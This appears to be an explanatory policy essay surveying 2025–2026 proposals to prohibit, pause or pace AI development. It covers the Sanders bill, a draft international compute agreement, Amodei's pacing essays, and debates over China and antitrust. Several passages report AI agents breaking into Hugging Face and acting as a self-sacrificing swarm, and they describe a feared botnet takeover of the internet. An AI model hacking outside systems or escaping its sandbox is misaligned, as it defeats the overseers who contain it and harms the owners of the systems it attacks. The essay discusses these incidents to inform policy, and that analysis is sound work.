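The Future of Life Institute made a new, broader demand on 22 October 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported. Its statement called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "broad scientific consensus ..." and "strong public buy-in". The full text is in Hardin's (2026) announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*.

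The signatories included Hinton, Bengio and Russell, the economist Daron Acemoğlu, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff Mike Mullen, the former Trump strategist Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry. The Center for AI Safety, the organisation behind the 2023 statement on extinction risk, soon reported more than 50,000 signatures and called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

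The two conditions for lifting the prohibition are hard to meet. Researchers' estimates of the danger range from below 1% to 99%, so a broad consensus could take decades, and the statement does not specify who would decide when it has been reached. Even if every researcher agreed that superintelligence was safe, the prohibition would continue if the public did not want it. Because public support is a separate requirement, people who disagree about the science can sign the same statement.

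Russell interprets the proposal more mildly. In comments that Hardin quotes, he called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", just a requirement for adequate safety measures. On this reading, his argument depends on only the first two premises. If safety research goes faster than the pessimists expect, developers can meet the requirement and continue their work.

The institute also published a poll in which 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that 95% did not want a race to superintelligence. He seems to have counted everyone except the 5% who supported unregulated development. Some of the 95% may want superintelligence with a few rules, so the 64% is a better guide to support for the statement.

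The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk but were not among the first signatories of this one. Some employees may not have signed because they feared for their careers. *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, an essay that divides the field into supporters of voluntary commitments and supporters of binding rules, mentions someone at a top company who would have signed if not for this fear.

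Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had worked on AI in the Trump White House, thought the statement was silly and counterproductive. Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that Ball argued any practical version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign". A signatory can approve of a prohibition without deciding whether inspectors may enter private data centres or what should happen to a country that refuses. Alexander and others replied that a statement of consensus gives people a reason to work out such details.

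Even people who want a ban disagree about the wording. *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence* describes a separate statement for alignment researchers, mostly outside the leading companies. Some of them agreed with the statement but declined to sign it. One suggestion was to write "ban or pause", to make clear that a pause could be indefinite and a ban could be temporary.

### The Sanders bill

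Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. He and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, introduced the bill on 23 September.

Sanders presented the legislation as a way to hold companies to their promises in his announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all said they would pause or halt development if their systems outgrew their safeguards, but Sanders argued that none had taken meaningful steps to do so.

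The bill combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause. According to a summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the ban covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. It also covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Because a system that only matches human performance would count, the ban covers AGI as well as superintelligence in the usual sense.

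The pause would apply to systems trained with 10^25 or more arithmetic operations, as Stan (2026) explains in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. It would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had clear rules. Companies would then need a federal charter to build or sell advanced AI. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years.

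The most far-reaching part of Sanders and Casar's bill may be its list of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that nobody could develop, own, fund or use a system that showed even one of them. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Others include deceiving people and helping to design weapons of mass destruction, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Sanders and Casar say that today's models can automate research and hack into computers, so by their own account the bill would outlaw models that companies already sell.

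Developers might keep some of these models by removing the dangerous abilities under the new department's supervision. That may be possible for knowledge of viruses, but it is much harder to see how a company could remove the ability to do AI research from a model that is good at programming and mathematics.

Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reports that one of them, the Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, said an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the present course. The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for AI safety, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted a more measured approach.

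The bill, now numbered S. 5493, had little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress and will lapse when that Congress ends in January 2027. Trump opposes international control of AI and told the UN in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". In November, Casar said he wanted the next Congress to take up a "skinny bill" dealing only with recursive self-improvement, which he thought some Republicans might support. *Reason* notes that the existing bill uses that term once and never defines it, so Casar would first have to define it.

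### The draft international agreement

The Sanders bill would also commit the United States to seeking agreements with other countries against superintelligence. Scher and colleagues have written the most detailed proposal for such an agreement, published as a preprint in November 2025 and as a conference paper in 2026.

The United States and China would lead a coalition and be the first members of its governing council. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American halt alone might gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A halt by both countries without worldwide enforcement might gain a couple of years before someone else caught up. The coalition would attract other states with security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure, and impose sanctions on some that refused to join.

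The agreement would then limit how much computation anyone may use to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation.

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Coalition approves and monitors the run |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |

The upper limit is a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders bill. It is also below the compute used to train some models already public in 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations. The proposal would let people keep using existing models but ban training new ones with that much compute. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because no one knows how much compute it would take to train a dangerous system.

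To enforce the limit, governments would have to know where the chips are. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips through sales records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers. New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. Nobody would be allowed to keep more computing power than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, provide outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

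The 16-chip limit makes it very slow to train a large model in secret but does little to stop somebody from training a medium-sized one. If each chip performs 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 16 chips need roughly four years to reach 10^24 operations but only about two weeks to reach 10^22, where monitoring is supposed to begin.

In monitored facilities, inspectors would check whether chips were running existing models or training new ones. At first, the inspectors would need continuous physical access. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips might do some of the checking, so that fewer inspections would be needed.

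The coalition would also restrict research into better general-purpose algorithms and into anything that would make the agreement harder to verify. It would allow AI for particular purposes, such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the forbidden research, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. Approved training runs could use only known methods. If inspectors found a new method in one, they would have evidence of forbidden research.

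Countries in the agreement would stop selling chips and chip-making machines to countries outside it. They would respond to violations with diplomacy and economic sanctions, and could then use "other means at their disposal to disrupt, slow, or impede" the violating project. This wording is less specific than the air strike Yudkowsky proposed, but it does not rule one out.

The restrictions could end once alignment researchers had been solving problems for years and agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence. Scher and colleagues also suggest requiring strong controls against misuse and a single, globally monitored project to continue development. They expect this could take decades.

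They concede that the plan would give up useful AI abilities, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and end the American lead. Inspections could leak secrets, and some of the powers involved could help an authoritarian government. They also concede that the political will does not exist yet, so they propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding the stricter rules later.

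### Lost benefits

A halt could delay new medicines and economic growth. Casar answers that his bill would not pause all AI and that he looks forward to medical breakthroughs. Many signatories of the 2025 statement want companies to build specialised tools for medicine and energy instead of superintelligence. This addresses only part of the objection. A specialised system may find a drug, but a more general one might also design the trial and identify a use for the drug that nobody had looked for.

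People who agree that AI could be dangerous may still disagree about a halt, because the balance of lives saved and lost depends on their assumptions. If superintelligence would prevent a tenth of the roughly 60 million deaths in the world each year, a 20-year halt would lead to 120 million deaths that superintelligence would have prevented. A halt that reduced the risk of extinction by five percentage points would save, on average, 400 million of the 8 billion people now alive, but one that reduced it by one point would save only 80 million, fewer than would die because of the halt. Counting future generations makes the case for a halt much stronger, while expecting superintelligence to cure ageing strengthens the case for going ahead.

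### Power for the enforcers

To enforce a halt, governments would need to track chips, watch researchers and inspect private computers, and a bad government could use the same powers against its opponents. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because if a company built an aligned superintelligence, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. They add that states already inspect nuclear plants and restrict some nuclear research, and that the coalition could limit abuse through narrow legal powers and shared control.

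The reply is convincing if superintelligence is near. Someone who thinks it is a century away, or impossible, would consider the new surveillance a real danger, but not dictatorship by an AI company. The nuclear comparison is also limited, because computers are much more widely owned than uranium.

### Hidden projects and better algorithms

A government could sign the agreement and cheat. Training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive chips and a lot of electricity, which makes a project hard to hide, but inspectors can only check chips they have found. Scher and colleagues therefore reject voluntary registration of chips, since the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding some. They also admit that leaders who suspected a secret project might abandon the agreement and race to build superintelligence first.

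A country could also openly abandon the agreement and, because the draft lets countries keep their chips, start training quickly. Destroying the chips and the chip factories might force it to spend a decade or more rebuilding, but would also take away the AI that people use today. Scher and colleagues let countries keep their chips as a compromise, which gives other countries less time to respond if one leaves.

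Progress in algorithms is a greater difficulty. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need 10^24 in a little over four years. The limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year and to less than one after three to give the same protection. Governments would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider both wrong and impractical.

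This is why they want to restrict research, although they call doing so "normally a bad idea". If restrictions slowed the yearly improvement in efficiency from threefold to 1.2-fold, the same hundredfold reduction in computation would take about 25 years instead of four. But a single discovery could shorten that time considerably. The transformer alone reduced the computation needed about sevenfold, and a very different method might need far fewer chips.

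Scher and colleagues also wanted the halt to begin before AI could do much of the work of AI research. Once AI can do that work, a country could run existing models to find better algorithms, so inspectors would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them. METR's finding that AI is probably behind most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic suggests this point is close or has already passed. A government that adopted the draft now would probably need some of the more invasive controls the draft was meant to avoid.

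### Whether the danger is too speculative

Critics such as Narayanan and Kapoor oppose policies built around a superintelligence that does not exist. Reason objects that the Sanders bill would ban systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. Supporters of a halt reply that if the first serious failure is permanent, acting after the harm would be too late. *Which side of the AI safety community are you in* compares binding AI rules to American drug regulation, under which companies may not sell a medicine until trials have shown that it is safe. The comparison supports putting the burden of proof on developers, but a drug company can begin by testing a small dose on a few volunteers, and it is unclear what the equivalent would be for a superintelligence.

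Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, because the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. Engineers can estimate those risks from tests and operating records, whereas the 10% comes from opinion surveys. The argument still partly holds if the chance of extinction is much lower. The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament gave a 0.38% chance of extinction by AI before 2100, which is still higher than the roughly 0.05% or less that the comparison implies for nuclear risks.

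But most countries with nuclear power dealt with its risks through containment buildings, backup cooling and inspectors rather than a ban. The comparison therefore supports strict precautions more clearly than a halt. To use it to argue for a halt, Scher and colleagues also need their first premise, that nobody yet knows what precautions would work for a superintelligence.

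## Proposals to slow AI development

Within nine hours on 12 September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI endorsed pacing, which means slowing AI development without stopping it. They left open how much to slow down and who should decide.

### How pacing differs from a halt

A halt would keep AI systems about as capable as they are until someone lifts it, while pacing would let them keep improving, but more slowly than they otherwise would. For example, METR's estimate implies that if Anthropic halved its current rate of progress, it would only return to its rate before October 2025, which hardly anyone called slow at the time.

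Companies or governments could slow progress in at least three ways. They could block any model that crosses a capability threshold until its safety and security have improved to match. They could make a developer wait before it uses a new model to help build the next one. Or they could limit the computing power a developer uses for AI research. The first method can turn into a halt, because the block lasts as long as the safety work takes.

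In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explains why he prefers pacing. He believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and that if careful companies stopped, authoritarian governments might build it first. He also thinks extra time is valuable only if researchers have something to study. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or significantly deceive people, so studying them during a pause would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn a great deal from today's models about what can go wrong. He thinks even one or two more years before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

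Someone could accept all of this about the models and still support a halt, because researchers could keep studying existing models and the draft international agreement would let people keep most of them. To justify building new models, Amodei has to rely on his other reasons or argue that the next models will reveal problems that existing ones don't.

Many researchers inside the companies share his preference, but they are a self-selected group, because someone who thinks the work should stop altogether has little reason to stay. Coxon, for example, resigned. Some do stay, such as the Google DeepMind engineer who endorsed the Sanders bill.

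### The competition problem

Leading AI companies may not slow down even if they think they are moving too fast. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, a problem in game theory. The table gives a simple version with two companies. Each number is how good the result is for that company, taking both profit and safety into account.

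| | Company B slows | Company B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company A slows** | A: 3, B: 3 | A: 0, B: 4 |
| **Company A races** | A: 1 more than by slowing (4), B: 0 | A: 1, B: 1 |

Companies A and B would both rather slow down together, which is worth 3 to each, than both race, which is worth 1 to each. But if B slows down, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing down. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B, so both race.

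A government can change this by fining any company that races. If the fine reduced a company's payoff by 2, racing would be worth 2 when the other company slowed and −1 when both raced, so slowing would be better in either case.

The companies may also fear an accident more than the table assumes. If racing ahead alone were worth only 2, because a catastrophe would hurt the winner too, neither company would want to break a joint slowdown, but each would still want to race if it expected the other to. If *p* is the chance that the other company slows, slowing would be worth 3*p* and racing 1 + *p*, so a company would do better to slow if *p* is above one half. Outside inspectors could then make a slowdown work without a penalty, by giving the companies good reason to believe each other.

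The more companies there are, the harder it is for each to trust that all the others will slow down. If a company has four rivals and each has an 85% chance of slowing down, the chance that all four do is only about 52%.

Amodei thinks a company can sometimes gain by acting alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes asking new recruits who chose Anthropic for one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice, an effect he calls a "race to the top". This probably works best for practices that require little sacrifice compared with the value of good staff, and giving up months of progress could be a far greater sacrifice.

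### The requests of June, July and September

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic published a post warning that AI might soon be able to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. Anthropic disclosed that Claude already wrote more than 80% of the company's code. It wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development (quoted in Tech Newsday, *Anthropic calls for global slowdown in advanced AI development*, 2026), and added that a global slowdown would "likely be a good thing".

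Anthropic called for a coordinated way to slow or pause AI development, which Axios describes as the first explicit call of this kind from a frontier company. Anthropic did not promise to pause by itself. The headline of SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026) makes the proposal sound like a demand to stop at once.

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and other companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. Society might therefore need "the option to buy time", they wrote, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee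 Open Letter*. But every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to act alone.

Nolan reports that the employees asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if this ever became necessary. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Someone who expected never to need such tools could still sign, so the number of signatures doesn't show how many employees wanted a slowdown that summer.

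On the first day, akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list with 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Mowshowitz later counted 1,224 and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the statement. Amodei signed it himself.

Amodei went further in his essay of 12 September, writing, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was that a swarm of agents in the Hugging Face incident had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective", with members sacrificing themselves for the group's success.

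Nobody was hurt in that incident, but Amodei thinks a more capable and equally misaligned swarm could have caused catastrophic damage. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He estimates the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars and expects the scale to keep growing if developers do not add safeguards.

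Amodei warns about what agents might be able to do between March and September 2027, but gives no probability that they will do it. The nearest comparable forecast comes from the LEAP panel, whose median answers imply a chance of roughly 16% (a quarter of 62%) that AI will cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2031. The panel answered before the Hugging Face incident, but Amodei is worried about a much earlier date than most of its experts had in mind.

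His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, continuing access like that of an employee. The evaluators check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of both finished models and the training process.
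2. **Democratic coordination.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support for legal reasons.
3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

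Anthropic committed to the first step alone, whatever other companies did. The evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Their presence could make a later promise to slow down believable, which the second version of the two-company game requires, but it wouldn't slow development by itself.

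### Responses to the essay

Musk replied first, writing "Dario is right". According to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, he had signed the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause but had stayed out of the industry's own calls for a slowdown. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". In a post quoted by Reece (2026), in *Pacing the frontier*, he also promised to give independent evaluators employee-like access at OpenAI.

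Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, was more guarded, calling the direction correct but saying "the details need working through". None of the three said how much his company would slow down. Altman later said that AI progress would remain rapid but should be slower than it could be, because monitoring and formal arguments that a system is safe have significant costs. ABC News quotes him as saying that pacing "will be well worth this cost".

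A few days before the essay, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, had written that the company wanted mandatory national safety requirements and would support international methods for deciding when development should slow or stop.

Hinton also supported a slowdown. Wood (2026) reports in *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence* that Hinton called the risk of losing control significant and said that experts who give odds are guessing. These views are consistent, because not knowing the odds of a serious danger is a reason to proceed slowly. Bengio, who signed the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, goes further than the companies and wants governments to act now.

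Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, opposed a coordinated slowdown. So did Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who told a conference in San Francisco three days after the essay, "Run as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026).

### What companies and governments have done since

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord provides for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. It is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Its signatories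 include both companies whose leaders had just argued against slowing down. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

The accord may spread the first step of Amodei's plan to other companies, but it doesn't commit them to slowing down. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A promise to self-police means little if managers can ignore their own staff, so the accord's effect depends heavily on whether the outside evaluators can report what they find.

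During a Chinese state visit in September, the White House also set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline is a small part of Amodei's third step. Anthropic began working with embedded evaluators.

On 30 November Amodei published the sequel to his essay, which turned from voluntary action to legislation. Amodei proposes five principles for a federal law:

- Companies assess the risks of each new frontier model and disclose serious incidents.
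- Government agencies, or organisations they license, test frontier models.
- Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
- A speed limit prevents AI from building its own successors without people's involvement or understanding.
- Developers may not train or deploy models above certain capability thresholds until safety and security have improved to match.

The government could also block a company from releasing a model, or from training or using it internally, if the model posed an unacceptable risk to the public. States would remain free to pass stricter rules in most areas. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they comply with the new law. The sponsors of the three strongest state laws on frontier AI had already called the year's incidents a "warning shot" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier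 AI Safety Laws* (2026).

Anthropic took two further steps by itself. It delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. It said no incident had prompted the delay and that it would extend it if necessary. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company will also experiment with a 14-day waiting period after training each model that "advances the frontier". During that time it won't use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable.

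### How much these measures would slow AI

Amodei wants the law to impose a longer waiting period, of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. Suppose the next model would take four months to build with the old model's help, and a new model makes research twice as fast. If developers can use the new model at once, the work takes two months. If they have to wait two months, they do half the work at the old speed and the rest in one more month, for a total of three. As long as the wait is shorter than the whole job would take at the old speed, the delay is:

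delay = L × (1 − 1/s)

If a new model makes research twice as fast, a waiting period before it can be used delays progress by half the length of the wait. If it makes research ten times as fast, the delay is nine-tenths of the wait. A waiting period of a given length therefore causes a longer delay as AI becomes more useful for research, and the delays add up over successive models.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project used a more detailed model to estimate the effects. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives these medians, which he calls highly uncertain:

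| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The estimates for the longer period generously assume that it begins in January 2027 and applies to every model improvement. For the six-week delay in pretraining, Lifland's model gives a slowdown of only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's researchers can keep working during the delay, so it barely slows their research.

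Amodei calls the same six weeks "very substantial", because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland may both be right, since a delay can use up much of a company's lead while hardly changing when dangerous AI arrives. Lifland's figure also leaves out the benefit of better security for the model's weights, which makes theft less likely even if the model arrives on the same date. A reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work.

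Lifland mainly objects that the whole plan is too weak. He thinks people need many years to learn how to align superintelligence, even with AI helping. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume research only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as the United States could without losing.

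He also distrusts pacing that depends on judging whether each model is safe enough, because he argues that the science of risk assessment is so immature that these judgements will always be contested. He prefers a cap on the computing power companies use for AI research, which inspectors could measure without having to agree on whether a model is safe. But a cap slows harmless research as well as dangerous research, and someone still has to decide how high to set it.

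Amodei says that the race to the top on safety works better if Anthropic is the leading company, but admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to lead the race to the top, and so encourages others to run both races. He considers this a bad trade because he thinks even the best present safety practices are "woefully inadequate". Amodei answers that the other companies would be less careful without Anthropic. No one can know how the past six years would have gone without it, but METR's finding that Anthropic's own progress has doubled in speed makes the downside of Amodei's strategy easier to see than its benefit.

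### Disputes over motives

David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow their own AI development without waiting for the government. He wrote on 12 September that if they didn't, their statements were "just another bid for regulatory capture". Regulatory capture means that a company shapes the rules to suit itself, for example by supporting requirements that smaller competitors can't afford.

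Anthropic has since met part of the challenge by delaying its own training run. The waiting period is also a poor way to protect its lead, because Anthropic applies it to models that advance the frontier, and a competitor that is catching up can use its own new models immediately. Other parts of the plan could help protect that lead, since a rich company can afford evaluators and risk assessments more easily than a new one. However, rules limited to frontier developers would spare most small companies.

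Dave Karpf, who has long written about manifestos by technology executives, agrees in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. But he points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested slowing down. Karpf doubts that the industry should regulate itself, even if Amodei's concern is genuine. Amodei's November proposal partly answers this objection, because it would give the government the power to block his own company's models.

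Marcus thinks that talk of extinction enriches AI companies, and others call it marketing. Anthropic's share offering raised a record $81 billion on 19 November. Eleven days later, when the company announced its training delay, its shares rose 15.9%, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Caution and a high share price can therefore go together, although the one-day rise could have had other causes, and investors might like a company that manages its risks.

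The company's prospectus also warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". That is weak evidence about motives either way, because under American law companies are expected to tell investors about serious risks. Altman's decision to postpone OpenAI's own share offering is harder to explain as marketing. He said that the company had too much safety work to do, although it was reportedly still seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

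Opponents of slowing AI development also have commercial interests. Nvidia sells more chips if companies train more models, and LeCun runs a company that competes with those issuing the warnings. Such interests are a good reason to look for evidence from people who don't have them, but they are not evidence about whether agents could take over the internet by next September.

### Whether there is any need to slow down

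Constantin reports that LeCun considers the warnings deluded and destructive. In Seoul in October, LeCun argued against slowing AI development. He expects progress to be gradual and thinks engineers can build controllable machines as they go. If he is right, slowing down would delay useful technology and frighten the public for no reason.

If LeCun is right, the harm done by slowing AI development depends on the method. A rule that blocks only models with inadequate safeguards would do fairly little harm, because good engineers would soon supply the safeguards. A waiting period or a cap on computing power would slow everybody, however safe their models were. LeCun's view is therefore a better argument against waiting periods and caps than against safeguard rules. The Hugging Face incident makes blanket opposition to pacing harder to defend, since even by his account a company had failed to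 build an adequate sandbox.

Trump rejected the warnings the day after the essay. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that he told reporters in Ireland that "very negative forces" were raising fears of things "that won't happen". He conceded that "we could put guardrails", but said the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins". Coming first would be no advantage, however, if the first country to build superintelligence lost control of it.

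### Competition with China

Sacks and others in the technology industry argue that a slowdown would let China catch up. Amodei accepts much of this argument. He wrote in September that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because otherwise Chinese projects "will pull ahead". Anthropic has also argued that democracies must lead in AI so that they, rather than authoritarian governments, shape the rules for it.

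According to Amodei, American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Chinese developers continue at full speed, the six-week delay alone would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. Amodei thinks one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk, but a slowdown by American companies alone can't provide that much time, because it would take up their whole lead or more.

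A week of delay may shorten the American lead over China by less than a week, because Chinese developers who learn from American models would also slow down somewhat if those models improved more slowly. Amodei also wants to extend the lead, and supports three bills that would tighten controls on advanced chips. Mowshowitz favours tighter controls too. Amodei also wants China to cooperate on safety, but stricter controls could make it less willing to do so.

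Otherwise the extra time has to come from an agreement with China. Lifland thinks Amodei underrates this, because Amodei rarely mentions international coordination in his second essay while promising that the right choices can make the risks "very small". A hotline for incidents is useful after something has gone wrong, but it doesn't let either country check how fast the other is developing AI.

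### Antitrust law

American AI companies that want to slow down together face an obstacle in antitrust law, which forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, such as fixing prices or limiting production. Agreeing to delay the release of better models would make customers wait longer for them. That is much closer to what the law is meant to prevent than sharing methods for securing models, which would do customers little harm.

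Amodei therefore asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering talks about safety. Altman said safety work need not wait for one. On 18 September, six days after the essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

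The subscribers will probably need more evidence than the posts of 12 September. American courts generally look for evidence that competitors coordinated, and several executives can praise the same essay without coordinating. But the case may discourage the companies from discussing a common timetable, which the second step of Amodei's plan requires.

In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published antitrust experts' answers in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but welcomed guidance from regulators. An exemption could protect companies that used safety as an excuse to avoid competing, while guidance could clarify which conversations are acceptable without removing the law's protection for customers. But guidance mainly shows what regulators will tolerate, and it doesn't bind private plaintiffs, such as the chatbot subscribers,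 or the courts that hear their cases.

Companies can avoid much of the antitrust problem by acting separately, as Anthropic did with its evaluators and its training delay, but then each bears the disadvantages of slowing down alone. Legislation avoids both difficulties. If a statute made every frontier developer wait 60 days before using a new model for research, the companies would not need to make an agreement with each other. They could also lobby for the statute together, because American antitrust law largely protects joint requests to the government.
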